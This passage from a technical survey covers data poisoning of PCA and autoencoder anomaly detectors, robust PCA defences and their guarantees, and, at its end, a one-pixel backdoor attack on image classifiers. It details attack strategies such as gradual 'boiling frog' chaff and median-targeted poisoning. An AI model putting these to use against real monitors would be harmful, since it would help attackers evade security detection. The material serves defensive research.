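Poisoning in a single week needs an immediate increase of about 18% to reach the 50% mark, which Nelson contrasts with growth of only 5% a week. But three weeks of 5% growth compound to about 16%, so by the end the attacker is sending almost as much extra traffic as in the single-week attack. The benefit is mainly stealth, because traffic never jumps suddenly. The difference between 16% and 18% means little, since one figure comes from recorded traffic and the other from the simulation.

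The weekly check did little to stop the attack. At growth rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, the detector rejected only about 5% of the chaff each week. At 15%, it rejected considerably more at first, but after about a month the rejection rate had fallen to the same level. By then enough chaff had entered the training data to shift the detector's model of normal traffic. The check relies on the detector that the attacker is poisoning, so it becomes less useful as the attack proceeds.

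### Ordinary outages can do the same

The normal subspace can also go wrong without an attacker. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, found this when they applied software written by Lakhina and his co-authors to Abilene and to Géant, a network connecting research institutions in 30 European countries. Instead of traffic volume, their version of the detector tracked entropy, a measure of how widely traffic is spread over addresses and ports. If many people suddenly visit one website, for example, the entropy of the destination addresses falls.

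On 15 November 2005, Géant suffered several outages during which only two of its 23 entry routers carried traffic. These should have been easy to detect, but the detector made only eight detections across all the routers in the 18 hours that Ringberg and colleagues examined. The first outage stopped traffic on 75 of the 77 input links, but when the researchers measured each link separately, the detector flagged fewer than 13%. The outages added so much variance that they became part of the leading components, so the detector treated them as normal.

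Ringberg and colleagues recommend removing large anomalies before calculating the components. They also warn that a coarse filter may miss medium-sized anomalies, which can still contaminate the subspace. A boiling frog attacker would add chaff in this range, small enough to pass the filter but large enough to rotate a component.

Their study also shows how hard it is to choose the number of components. On one set of Géant data, the false alarm rate ranged from 3.1% to 15.8% as the number of components varied between two and six. On another, it rose from 9.2% with six components to 31.6% with eight. A common rule keeps components until one contains a spike more than three standard deviations from its mean, but for one set of Abilene data, this rule kept no components. An operator who adds components in the hope of resisting poisoning may therefore also get many more false alarms.

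Ringberg and colleagues could not measure how many anomalies the detector missed in general, because they inspected only the events it had flagged. Nelson could measure missed attacks because he had inserted them himself. Brauckhoff, Salamatian and May later attributed the sensitivity that Ringberg and colleagues found to PCA's failure to account for how traffic in one slot relates to traffic in the next. They proposed a replacement that does so, and Nelson lists its resistance to poisoning as a question for future work.

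### Autoencoders proved harder to poison

Many newer anomaly detectors use an autoencoder instead of PCA. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a shorter code and reconstructs the input from that code. The detector raises an alarm if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. This resembles the residual test, except that an autoencoder can also learn curved relationships between measurements, while PCA finds only flat subspaces.

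In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested whether gradual poisoning works on autoencoders that monitor industrial equipment. Their attacker falsifies a sensor's readings, such as by reporting a low water level in a full tank so that it overflows. The operator regularly retrains the autoencoder on new readings that raised no alarm. The attacker knows the model, its weights and the retraining schedule. To succeed, the attacker must get the final attack accepted without causing false alarms on honest readings, since those alarms might make the operator suspicious.

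Kravchik and Shabtai tried two ways of producing the poison. In the simpler one, the attacker starts from readings that the detector accepts and moves them part of the way towards the intended attack. If the new readings raise an alarm, the attacker takes a smaller step. Otherwise, the attacker adds the readings to the training data and continues from there. The second method works backwards through the network's training steps to calculate how each change to the poison would affect the detector's error on the final attack. It takes much longer but was usually more effective.

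They first used artificial waves ranging from −1 to 1, with an alarm threshold of 0.2. When the autoencoder processed a whole wave at once, both methods could hide a change of up to 0.4, but hiding a change that large took more poisoned samples than clean training samples. Practical detectors usually process short, overlapping stretches of a signal, so each false reading affects several predictions. In this setup, neither method could hide a significant change at the top of the wave. Such changes are often the most useful to an attacker because they push a reading beyond its normal range and make the equipment respond.

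The real data came from a small water treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. Kravchik and Shabtai selected ten attacks from its records in which someone had falsified sensor values. Most were too large to hide, so the researchers made them smaller. Even then, only four of the ten got past the detector. One needed no poison because its error was already below the alarm threshold of 0.2, and lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped it. The other three needed only one or two poisoned sequences, but they failed when the autoencoder also monitored two related sensors.

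Kravchik and Shabtai offer two explanations. Physical laws connect the sensors in a plant, so a false water level conflicts with the measured flow into the tank. Their autoencoder also had few adjustable parameters, so it was difficult to change its response to the attack without also changing its response to genuine readings. The first explanation may not carry over to internet traffic, where a route can become busier for many ordinary reasons. Kravchik and Shabtai did not test PCA on the same data, so their results do not show that an autoencoder would have resisted the chaff on Abilene.

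*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) is less reassuring about industrial autoencoders. It reports that an attacker can corrupt such a detector's training so that the detector accepts specific attacks, with little effect on normal operation. The poisoned readings must avoid detection, and an attacker who does not know the retraining schedule has to inject them several times.

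## Replacing variance with a robust measure of spread

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), who poisoned the Abilene monitor, also built a defence for it in *Antidote*. Their detector, ANTIDOTE, keeps Lakhina's residual test but finds its components with PCA-GRID, a robust form of PCA that replaces variance with a measure of spread based on medians. It also uses a new alarm threshold, the Laplace threshold, which relies on medians too.

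### The median absolute deviation

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of a list of numbers is the median of their distances from the list's median. For example, the median of 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 95 is 8, and the distances from it are 4, 2, 1, 0, 1, 3 and 87. In order, these are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 87, so the MAD is 2. The table compares the two measures of spread as the last number grows.

| Last of the seven numbers | Standard deviation | MAD |
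|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 95 | 33.1 | 2 |
| 950 | 356.2 | 2 |

An attacker would have to replace four of the seven numbers to push the MAD up without limit. Like the median, the MAD has a breakdown point of about one half. For normally distributed data, the MAD is about two thirds of the standard deviation, so statisticians usually multiply it by 1.4826 to make the two comparable. This scaling doesn't change which direction has the largest MAD.

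### How PCA-GRID finds a direction

Croux and co-authors published PCA-GRID in 2007. Suppose it receives seven pairs of readings from links A and B: (−3, −2), (−2, −3), (−1, −1), (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 3) and (0, 40). The first six lie close to the line A = B, and the seventh is an outlier.

PCA-GRID first centres the data on the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the readings. The outlier moves the mean to about (−0.4, 5.4), but the spatial median stays at (0, 0).

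Next, the algorithm projects the readings onto each direction in a grid of angles and computes the MAD of their scores. Here are four directions, with angles measured from link A's axis.

| Direction | Standard deviation of scores | MAD of scores |
|---|---|---|
| −45° | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| 0° | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 45° | 11.2 | 3.5 |
| 90° | 15.4 | 2.0 |

The standard deviation is largest at 90°, the direction of the outlier, whereas the MAD is largest at 45°, the direction of the other six readings. The algorithm then searches a narrower range around 45°. The MAD is 3.0 at both 22.5° and 67.5°, so 45° remains the best direction.

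A full grid search is impossible with many links. A direction among Abilene's 54 links depends on 53 angles, so trying every combination of five values per angle would take about 10³⁷ trials. PCA-GRID instead searches one plane at a time. It tries angles between its best direction so far and the first link's axis, keeps the best direction it finds, and repeats this for each remaining link. With five angles per plane, one pass takes 270 trials. Each further pass covers a narrower range of angles.

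After finding a direction, PCA-GRID removes it from the data by projecting every reading onto the space perpendicular to that direction. It then searches the projected data for the second component, and repeats the process until it has as many components as the detector needs.

The search gives only an approximate answer, because there is generally no efficient way to find the exact direction that maximises a measure such as the MAD. Nelson points out that the resistance to outliers comes from the MAD, not from the search. Li and Chen showed in 1985 that a direction chosen to maximise a measure of spread has the same breakdown point as the measure. Their result applies to the exact solution, so it does not guarantee that a grid search will find a direction close to that solution.

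### A threshold for residuals with long tails

The original detector sets its alarm threshold with the Q-statistic, which assumes normally distributed residuals. Nelson found that the residuals on Abilene had longer tails, with more large values than a normal distribution predicts. The Q-statistic still gave a reasonable threshold with ordinary PCA, but with PCA-GRID it greatly underestimated the spread of the residuals, so the detector would have raised alarms on too much normal traffic.

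One likely reason is that ordinary PCA chooses its components to minimise the sum of squared residuals, which keeps the largest residuals down. PCA-GRID does not choose its components to reduce the residuals of outlying readings, so those residuals stay large.

ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and longer tails than the normal distribution, to the squared residuals. The median of the squared residuals sets its centre, and their MAD sets its width. The operator chooses what share of the fitted distribution should lie above the threshold. If that share is 1%, the threshold is 5.6 MADs above the median, compared with 3.4 for a normal distribution with the same median and MAD. For 0.1%, the figures are 9.0 and 4.6.

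The longer tail prevents false alarms on clean data, and the median and MAD protect the threshold from poisoning. A few huge residuals in the training week would inflate a threshold based on variance and let larger floods through, but they barely move a median. Nelson justifies the Laplace shape empirically. The Laplace distribution is symmetric and squared residuals cannot be negative, so it is at best a rough fit, but in his experiments the new threshold was consistently more reliable than the old one.

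### Results on Abilene

Nelson tested ANTIDOTE on the same weeks of traffic as the original detector, with the same chaff and simulated floods. Against the locally informed attacker, who adds chaff when the entry link is busy, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the original at every level of chaff. At 10% chaff, the original missed 28% of floods and ANTIDOTE missed about 14%.

To compare the detectors across all thresholds, Nelson plotted the share of floods caught against the false alarm rate and measured the area under the curve. A perfect detector has an area of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. On clean traffic, ANTIDOTE's average area was slightly smaller than the original detector's. With 5% chaff, ANTIDOTE's area was larger, and it stayed fairly stable as the chaff increased, while the original's fell towards 0.5. Since the area does not depend on any one threshold, the improvement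 must come from PCA-GRID's components.

Nelson poisoned each of the 144 flows separately with 10% chaff. ANTIDOTE did better than the original detector on most flows, not only on average, and usually by a wide margin. Where the original detector did slightly better, both had areas under the ROC curve close to 1. Joseph and colleagues report that ANTIDOTE also has a significantly lower false alarm rate under poisoning.

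PCA-GRID also protected the two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, which had been vulnerable even without poisoning. One flow, which enters and leaves the network at Washington, remained moderately vulnerable under both methods.

These results probably overstate the defence's effectiveness slightly. Nelson compared PCA-GRID with several similar algorithms, chose it because it best resisted his poisoning attacks, and then evaluated it with attacks of the same kind.

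### Why random chaff still works

Globally informed chaff was the most damaging to ordinary PCA but the least effective against ANTIDOTE. Nelson attributes this to the attacker having optimised the chaff against PCA. Random chaff, sent by an attacker who knows nothing about the traffic, was as effective against ANTIDOTE as it had been against PCA.

In a hypothetical example, a link carries 97, 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 102 and 103 units in eight time slots, and the attacker can add 80 units in total.

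| Chaff added | Standard deviation | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 80 in the busiest slot | 29.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 in each of four slots (98, one 100, 101 and 103) | 11.4 | 10.5 |

Putting all the chaff in one slot has the greatest effect on the standard deviation and none on the MAD. Spreading it over half the slots splits the readings into two equal groups, one near 100 and the other near 120. The median is then 110, about 10 units from every reading, so the MAD becomes seven times as large.

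Random chaff does the same to a week of traffic, shifting about half of the readings along the target route and leaving the rest where they were. Nelson argues that this is difficult for any subspace method, since neither group is clearly the normal one. With the readings split roughly evenly, there is no minority of extreme readings for a robust method to ignore. He adds that random chaff still did much less damage than the informed attackers did to the original detector.

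### Poisoning over many weeks

Nelson also ran the boiling frog attack against ANTIDOTE, with the same simulated traffic, weekly check and growth rates as before.

| Weekly growth | Original detector | ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Misses over 50% of floods after ten weeks | Misses under 20% after ten weeks |
| 5% | Misses 50% after three weeks | Misses peak within a few weeks, then fall |
| 15% | Misses over 70% after three weeks | Misses peak within a few weeks, then fall |

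At the two faster rates, ANTIDOTE rejected a growing share of the chaff, until most of it was being discarded and the attack lost its effect. At 15% growth, the original detector had rejected a shrinking share, because its components had turned towards the chaff. PCA-GRID's components moved much less, so larger amounts of chaff stood out more.

But an attacker can choose to launch the flood in the week when misses peak, in which case the later decline doesn't help. The slow schedules are also more successful than they appear in the table. At 1% and 2% growth, ANTIDOTE rejected about 9% of the chaff each week, compared with about 5% for the original detector, so more than 90% still entered the training data. The share of missed floods kept rising slowly before appearing to level off.

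Legitimate traffic also drifts on a real network, so ANTIDOTE would have to distinguish lasting changes in customers' behaviour from chaff. If it rejected both, its model of normal traffic could become outdated and cause false alarms. Nelson's simulation could not show how often this would happen, because its legitimate traffic did not drift.

### An attacker who aims at the median

All the informed attackers in these experiments tried to increase variance, which ANTIDOTE does not use. Nelson leaves open what the worst possible attack on ANTIDOTE would be. He thinks poisoning is unlikely to ruin the detector completely, because ANTIDOTE uses robust estimates.

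An attacker could raise the median absolute deviation (MAD) by injecting points that look ordinary. The MAD is the median distance of the readings from their median, so it depends on how many readings lie beyond that distance, regardless of how far. Points just past it raise the MAD as much as points far away.

The running example shows how much this can matter. The clean data have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The attacker places points on the second axis, half on each side of the centre. The table gives the angle by which the leading component turns, assuming normally distributed clean data, a very large sample and an exact search.

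| Share of points injected | Distance from centre | Turn when maximising variance | Turn when maximising MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 | 90° | 3° |
| 2% | 12.5 | 90° | 6° |
| 2% | 5 | 0° | 16° |
| 10% | 2 | 0° | 40° |
| 23% | 1 | 0° | 79° |

For distant points, the MAD is clearly the better choice. The robust component rotates towards them only until their scores exceed the median distance, and the further out they are, the less rotation this takes. For nearer points, variance is the better choice. In the last row, nearly a quarter of the data sits one standard deviation out on the second axis. No outlier test would flag these points, and they don't affect ordinary PCA, but they turn the robust component most of the way to the second axis, even though their share of the data is less than half the breakdown point.

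The damage is limited at small contamination fractions. After a 16° turn, a hostile reading on the second axis keeps 96% of its residual, so a residual test would probably still catch it. After a 79° turn, it keeps only 19%.

An attacker on a network cannot place points freely, because chaff only adds to existing traffic. The attacker could plausibly adapt by adding the same amount of chaff in every slot with above-average traffic. In the eight-slot example, adding 20 units to each of the four busiest slots raises the MAD to 11.5, compared with 10.5 when the chaff fell on a mixture of busy and quiet slots. The attacker needs to see only the entry link, which the locally informed attacker already sees. None of Nelson's three attackers used this rule, so its effect on Abilene is unknown.

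Nelson also left out attackers who send chaff from several entry nodes at once, though he expects them to be more powerful. He suggests that ANTIDOTE might cope better than ordinary PCA with outages like those on Géant, but he did not test this. An outage lasting a small part of the training week should have little effect on a median, but one lasting half the week would split the data into two groups, as random chaff does.

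## Robust PCA with proven guarantees

Nelson tested ANTIDOTE only against particular kinds of chaff. Other forms of robust PCA have proofs that cover every attack within stated limits. The limits vary widely because researchers use the name "robust PCA" for several different problems. In some, the attacker changes scattered entries in the data, while in others the attacker replaces whole readings. *Easy, robust approximate message passing for planted spike models* (2026) uses the name for another problem, in which all the corrupted entries lie in a small square block of a symmetric matrix.

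In an invented data set for comparing the methods, 40 sensors take 40 readings, which fill a table with one row per sensor and one column per reading. After centring, 19 of the 38 honest readings are +1 at every sensor and the other 19 are −1 at every sensor. The attacker controls the remaining two readings, 5% of the total. One is +5 at the odd-numbered sensors and −5 at the even-numbered ones, and the other has the signs reversed.

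The 38 honest readings each have a squared score of 40 along the common direction, for a total of 1,520, while the two poisoned readings each have a squared score of 1,000 along the attacker's direction, for a total of 2,000. The leading component of ordinary PCA is therefore the attacker's direction.

### Scattered wrong entries

Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, assumed that most entries in the table are correct, but that some entries in unknown places may be wrong by any amount. Their method, principal component pursuit (PCP), splits the table M into a part L with few components and a part S that holds the errors:

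minimise ‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁, subject to L + S = M

The nuclear norm ‖L‖∗ is the sum of L's singular values, and ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of S's entries. Minimising them together favours an L with few components and an S with few non-zero entries. The weight λ is 1/√n, where n is the number of rows or columns, whichever is larger, so the analyst doesn't have to tune it. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best split without trying every possible set of wrong entries.

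The split makes sense only if L is not itself concentrated in a few entries. A table with a single 1 in the corner and zeros everywhere else has one component and one non-zero entry, so it could belong to either part. Candès and colleagues rule out such cases with an incoherence condition. Suppose L has r components, n₁ rows and n₂ columns. Let U hold the directions of the components, with one row per sensor, and let V hold the scores, rescaled to length 1 for each component, with one row per reading. For a parameter μ, the condition requires that

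- the squared length of each row of U is at most μr/n₁
- the squared length of each row of V is at most μr/n₂
- no entry of UVᵀ exceeds √(μr/(n₁n₂)) in absolute value

A small μ means no single sensor or reading dominates a component. If all 40 readings in the example were honest, μ would be 1, its lowest possible value.

For an n × n table, Candès and colleagues prove that PCP recovers L and S exactly, with probability very close to 1, if r is at most a constant times n/(μ(log n)²) and the errors affect at most a fixed share of the entries. The errors can have any size and sign, but their positions must be random. One use is video surveillance, where each column is a frame, L contains the still background and S contains whatever moves in front of it.

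An attacker who controls whole readings does not place errors at random. Suppose each of the 40 readings contained one error of size 5, each at a different sensor. These errors would form a table with 40 singular values of 5, and so a nuclear norm of 200. Putting them in S would add only 200/√40 = 31.6 to PCP's objective, so PCP would move them there. The two poisoned readings contain twice as many wrong entries, but these lie on one line, so they form a table with a single nonzero singular value of √2,000 = 44.7. Moving them to S would add 400/√40 = 63.2, so PCP leaves them in L, whose leading component is still the attacker's direction.

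Candès and colleagues recognised this limit, pointing out that no method can recover a column's true values if the errors exactly cancel them. They also describe an earlier guarantee by Chandrasekaran and co-authors that does not need the errors to be in random positions. It requires the largest number of errors in any column, multiplied by √(μr/n), to be less than 1/12. A single wholly corrupted column makes this product at least √n, so that guarantee does not apply either.

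### Whole corrupted readings

Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, let the attacker replace whole columns. Their method, Outlier Pursuit, changes the penalty:

minimise ‖L‖∗ + λ‖C‖₁,₂, subject to L + C = M

Here ‖C‖₁,₂ is the sum of the lengths of C's columns. A poisoned reading with 40 entries of size 5 now counts as its length, 31.6, instead of 200. The recommended λ is 3/(7√k), where k is the number of corrupted columns, so λ is 0.303 when k = 2. The table compares the objective values for three ways of splitting the invented data.

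| Split | Cost under PCP | Cost under Outlier Pursuit |
|---|---|---|
| Honest readings in L, poisoned ones outside | 102.2 | 58.2 |
| All readings in L | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Poisoned readings in L, honest ones outside | 285.1 | 117.6 |

PCP prefers to keep everything in L, while Outlier Pursuit separates the two poisoned readings from the rest.

Xu and colleagues prove that the method recovers the subspace of the honest readings exactly, and identifies every outlier outside it, if

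ε/(1 − ε) ≤ 9/(121μr)

The incoherence condition now applies only to the readings, so no single reading may dominate a component, although a single sensor may. In the example, μ and r are both 1 and the right-hand side is 0.074. Two poisoned readings give 2/38 = 0.053, which is within this limit, but three give 0.081, which exceeds it. The limit is stricter than necessary for this kind of poison. With a suitable λ, the correct split still has the lowest objective value until half the readings are poisoned.

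No method can succeed once the attacker's share of the readings passes a certain level. If the honest readings form r groups of equal size, each along its own axis, and the attacker adds another group of the same size along a new axis, there is no way to tell from the data which group is false. The attacker's share is then 1/(r + 1), or 20% for a subspace with four components, like the one in Lakhina's detector. The theorem covers at most 1.8% in that case, so neither it nor this argument settles whether a method can withstand attacks between 1.8% and 20%.

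The proof also assumes that the honest readings lie exactly in the subspace. A second theorem allows noise, but it guarantees only approximate recovery of the subspace and tolerates fewer outliers, at most 0.9% for one component. Outlier Pursuit identifies only outliers outside the subspace, so it would miss a large hostile reading along an honest component, as would a residual test.

Other methods for this problem make assumptions about the outliers that an attacker can violate. In *RANSAC Revisited*, Chen, Ma and Fattahi (2025) tested several of these methods on 500 points in 100 dimensions. The clean points lay in a ten-dimensional subspace, and the outliers lay in a separate plane with ten times the variance in each direction. Four widely used methods failed rapidly as the share of outliers grew. One of them assumes that the outliers do not share a low-dimensional subspace.

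An older method, RANSAC, performed better. It draws random points until they span a subspace of the required dimension, counts how many other points lie close to it, and keeps the subspace with the most nearby points. However, it failed when the analyst overestimated the dimension by one, and it took about 1,000 times as long when the dimension rose from 10 to 40. Chen and colleagues propose a replacement that first finds a somewhat larger subspace that nearly contains the right one, then searches within it. They prove that this method tolerates both noise and arbitrary outliers, and it does not require the dimension in advance. The final search still takes time that grows exponentially with the dimension. Some slowdown of this kind is expected because the general problem is NP-hard, so probably no fast method solves every case.

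### Random removal in high dimensions

Noise can hide poisoned readings when each reading contains many measurements. Suppose there are 10,000 measurements, each with noise of variance 1, and the honest signal adds a variance of 16 along one direction. A typical honest reading then lies about √10,000 = 100 from the centre, almost all of it due to noise. If the attacker places 5% of the readings at distance 30 along another direction, they are less than a third as far from the centre as a typical honest reading. But ε·a² is 0.05 × 30² = 45, well above 16, so the attacker's direction becomes the top principal component.

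*Principal Component Analysis with Contaminated Data* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2010) explains that this defeats methods that discard readings with a large Mahalanobis distance. Such methods can remove honest readings, and in simulations they sometimes did worse than ordinary PCA. The same problem affects *Robust Randomized Low-Rank Approximation with Row-Wise Outlier Detection* (2025), which guarantees near-perfect separation of corrupted rows only if their lengths fall well outside the range of honest rows.

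Xu, Caramanis and Mannor propose high-dimensional robust PCA (HR-PCA), which repeats three steps:

1. Run ordinary PCA on the remaining readings.
2. Project all the original readings onto the resulting components, set the most extreme scores to zero and average the squares. Keep these components if this robust variance is the highest so far.
3. Remove one reading at random, with a probability proportional to its total squared score on the current components.

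The third step will probably remove a poisoned reading if the poisoned readings supply much of the variance along a component; otherwise, they cannot have distorted the component much. In the invented data, the first component is the attacker's direction, where the honest readings score zero, so the method is certain to remove a poisoned reading. (With noise of variance 1, it would remove an honest reading about 2% of the time.) The attacker's remaining total of 1,000 is less than the honest 1,520, so the next round finds the common direction. When the two most extreme scores are set to zero, the robust variance is 36 along the common direction and zero along the attacker's, so HR-PCA returns the common direction.

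Xu and colleagues measure success by expressed variance, the share of the honest signal's variance that the returned components capture. They prove that, as the numbers of readings and measurements grow together, HR-PCA's expressed variance has a lower bound above zero for any contamination fraction under one half, which gives it a breakdown point of 50%. The proof requires the honest signal to have light tails and to outgrow the noise in any single direction, although the signal can be much smaller than the total noise.

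The bound falls quickly as ε grows. For a normally distributed signal and the suggested setting of the second step, it guarantees about 53% of the variance when ε is 1%, 21% when ε is 5% and only about 1% when ε is 20%. With a single component, a 21% guarantee allows the returned direction to be 63° away from the right one. These are worst-case figures, so the method may do much better in practice, but a defender could not rely on the proof alone. The later *Robust PCA in High-dimension* (Feng, Xu and Yan, 2012) replaces the method's random removal with a deterministic rule, which runs faster and keeps the 50% breakdown point.

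### Filtering until two variances agree

More recent methods come with proofs that the error stays small when ε, the share of the sample that an attacker replaces, is small. Jambulapati, Li and Tian (2020), in *Robust Sub-Gaussian Principal Component Analysis and Width-Independent Schatten Packing*, assume that the attacker sees the whole sample and can use any points as replacements. The honest data must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that in every direction their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a similar variance.

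Their filter starts by giving every reading the same weight. It finds the leading component of the weighted data and compares the ordinary variance along it with a robust estimate. If the two nearly agree, it returns the component. Otherwise, it reduces the weights of the readings with the highest squared scores, taking enough readings to hold a total weight of 2ε. The highest-scoring reading loses all its weight, and one with half that squared score loses half. The filter then starts again with the new weights.

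In the invented data, the ordinary variance along the first component is 2,000/40 = 50. A robust estimate that leaves out the two most extreme scores is zero, so the filter selects the four highest-scoring readings. The two poisoned readings among them lose all their weight. The other two are unpoisoned and score zero, so they keep theirs. In the next round, the leading component is the common direction, with an ordinary variance of 38 and a robust variance of 36, and the filter stops.

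Jambulapati and colleagues prove that whenever the two variances disagree, the poisoned readings supply more than half of the weighted squared scores in the selected group. Each reduction therefore takes more weight from poisoned readings than from honest ones. The poison has a total weight of only ε, so the honest readings can never lose more than that. The direction that the filter returns captures at least

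1 − C·ε·log(1/ε)

of the greatest possible variance, where C is a constant. The logarithm reflects what the attacker can delete. In a normal distribution, the most extreme 1% of values account for about 8% of the variance, so an attacker who replaces those readings can make an honest direction look weaker than it is. With heavier tails, the attacker could hide more.

For 40 sensors and ε = 5%, the guarantee requires about 1,800 readings times an unspecified constant, so it does not cover the invented data, even though the filter works there. The theorem also assumes that the honest data have mean zero. If the mean is unknown, the analyst can pair the readings and subtract one from the other, but this can double the contamination fraction because one poisoned reading contaminates the whole pair. *Mean-Shift PCA by Knockoff Mean* (2026) treats shifts in the mean as a separate problem and argues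 that several established forms of robust PCA cannot handle them effectively.

The filter can also be slow, since each round may remove only a few extreme readings. Jambulapati and colleagues offer a faster algorithm, but its error grows with the number of dimensions, d. Ignoring constants, the error bound for ε = 1% and d = 1,000 is 56% of the variance, compared with 5% for the simple filter. Moreover, the algorithm is fast only if few directions have nearly as much variance as the leading one.

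*Nearly-Linear Time and Streaming Algorithms for Outlier-Robust PCA* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) achieves the smaller error without this trade-off. Its algorithm tests a random mixture of the directions with the most variance, rather than the leading component alone. The mixture usually includes some of each direction, so an attacker can't hide one group of points by placing it at right angles to a more conspicuous group, as in the decoy example above. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the running time is proportional to nd/ε², compared with nd²/ε for the simple filter. With a million dimensions and ε = 1%, that is roughly 10,000 times shorter. A streaming version reads each point only once and needs memory roughly proportional to d/ε.

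Researchers have since used similar guarantees in other methods. *Tractable Gaussian Phase Retrieval with Heavy Tails and Adversarial Corruption* (2026) uses a robust PCA result for up to 1/36 (2.8%) contamination to help recover a signal from measurements that lack its phase. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) filters with components that each involve only a few measurements, and covers heavy-tailed data with up to 1% contamination.

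None of these guarantees covers the chaff on Abilene. Random chaff alters about half the readings in the training week, which is at or beyond the limit of every method whose guarantee depends on the share of corrupted readings. It alters only about 4% of the entries in the table, because an average route uses 4.5 of the 54 links. But this low share doesn't help PCP, because the altered entries fall on the same links at the same times and form a component of their own.

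### When the variance is right but the direction is wrong

The filtering guarantees concern the variance that a direction captures, not its angle from the true component. A direction at angle θ from the leading component, tilted towards the second, captures a variance of λ1 − (λ1 − λ2)sin²θ. If a method guarantees a share 1 − δ of the greatest variance, then

sin²θ ≤ δλ1 / (λ1 − λ2)

The eigengap is in the denominator, so the same guarantee allows a larger angle when the gap is small. With λ1 = 4 and a guarantee of 95%, the largest possible angles are:

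| Second variance | Eigengap | Largest angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 15° |
| 3 | 1 | 27° |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 39° |
| 3.8 | 0.2 | 90° |

In the last row, the second component captures 95% of the greatest variance, so a method could return it and still satisfy the guarantee. An attacker can exploit this with inconspicuous points. By the threshold calculated earlier, 2% of points at distance √(0.2/0.02) = 3.2 are enough to swap the two components. These points are only 1.6 standard deviations from the centre along the second axis. They barely change the variance, so they would not trigger a filter.

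Jambulapati, Li and Tian remark that the problem is not well posed when many directions have nearly the greatest variance. The guarantee is still useful to a defender when the attacker's target is a direction in which honest data vary little. If the variances along two axes are 4 and 1, turning the first component all the way to the second axis would leave it with only 25% of the greatest variance, which a 95% guarantee rules out. If two components have similar variances, the detector can avoid the problem by keeping both.

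Jambulapati, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box k-to-1-PCA Reductions*, studied how errors build up when a method finds several components one at a time, removing each from the data before looking for the next. They prove that if each step captures a share 1 − δ of the greatest remaining variance, the final set captures at least that share of the variance the best set would capture. The result does not require eigengaps, which earlier papers had described as necessary. When accuracy is measured by angle instead, the procedure can lose accuracy even with two components in three dimensions if the accuracy demanded at each step is too low relative to the gap and the spread of the variances. They apply the variance result to the filter by Diakonikolas and co-authors to obtain the several components a detector needs.

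### Regression with a recovered subspace

*Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2016) used robust subspace recovery to protect principal component regression from poisoning. The attacker knows the learning algorithm and adds n₁ examples to n honest ones, choosing both their features and outcomes. The honest features lie close to a k-dimensional subspace.

The method first looks for the n examples that best fit a k-dimensional subspace. Without noise, this finds the right subspace if and only if n₁ plus the largest number of honest examples in any subspace of dimension k − 1 is less than n. Suppose there are n = 350 honest examples in k = 10 dimensions, but 300 of them lie in only nine. An attacker can add n₁ = 50 examples in a false ten-dimensional subspace that contains those nine dimensions. The false subspace then contains 350 examples, as many as the true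 one, so the learner cannot tell which is right. If no ten honest examples shared a nine-dimensional subspace, the attacker would need 341. With noise, recovery also requires that every wrong subspace fit the honest examples not displaced by the attacker's worse than the right subspace fits all the honest examples.

Even if the defender finds the subspace, the attacker can add examples that lie within it but have false outcomes. Liu and colleagues therefore project the data onto the subspace and fit a trimmed regression, which counts only the n smallest squared errors. A poisoned example must have a small error to influence the fit, which limits how far it can pull the predictions. The bound on the prediction error is proportional to σ², the variance of the noise in the honest outcomes, so the attacker has no effect if there is no noise. With one poisoned example for every seven honest ones,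 the bound is about 17σ² times a logarithmic factor that depends on the required confidence level.

These proofs assume that the learner can find the best set of n examples, which takes exponential time. The practical version alternates between fitting the model and keeping the n examples with the smallest errors until the set stops changing. Liu and colleagues prove that this process converges, but not that it finds the best set, so the guarantees do not apply to the program they tested.

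Liu and colleagues tested the practical version on 400 generated examples with 400 features, where the poisoned examples lay in a subspace that shared half its dimensions with the honest one. With ten-dimensional honest data and between 10 and 150 poisoned examples, the method identified every poisoned example, as long as the analyst did not underestimate the dimension or overestimate the number of honest examples. Outlier Pursuit's success rate fell sharply from 20 poisoned examples onwards, but it still exceeded its theoretical guarantee, which covers at most two in this setting. The trimmed regression predicted almost as accurately as ordinary regression trained on unpoisoned data.

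All of these data were synthetic, and the poisoned features were random points in a chosen subspace. The experiments did not test whether an attacker who knew the program could steer its alternating search towards a bad set of examples.

*On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) studies regression without the low-dimensional assumption and lets the attacker corrupt any small share ε of the examples. Its fast algorithm for normally distributed features works when ε is below roughly 1/κ, where κ measures how unequal the variances are in different directions. κ is very large when the features lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, as in the data Liu and colleagues had in mind, so the guarantee would cover almost no poisoning there unless the analyst first removed the directions with little variance.

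## Backdoored images and the spectral signature

The robust methods above try to keep poisoned points from determining the leading component. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) let them determine it, then use that component to find the poisoned examples. Their defence protects image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to a class such as "bird" or "cat".

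In one example, the attacker takes pictures of planes, changes one pixel in each to grey, labels the pictures "bird" and adds them to the training data. The attacker knows the network's design and training method, but the victim trains it. If the backdoor works, the network classifies any plane with the grey pixel as a bird.

### Why the trigger becomes a strong feature

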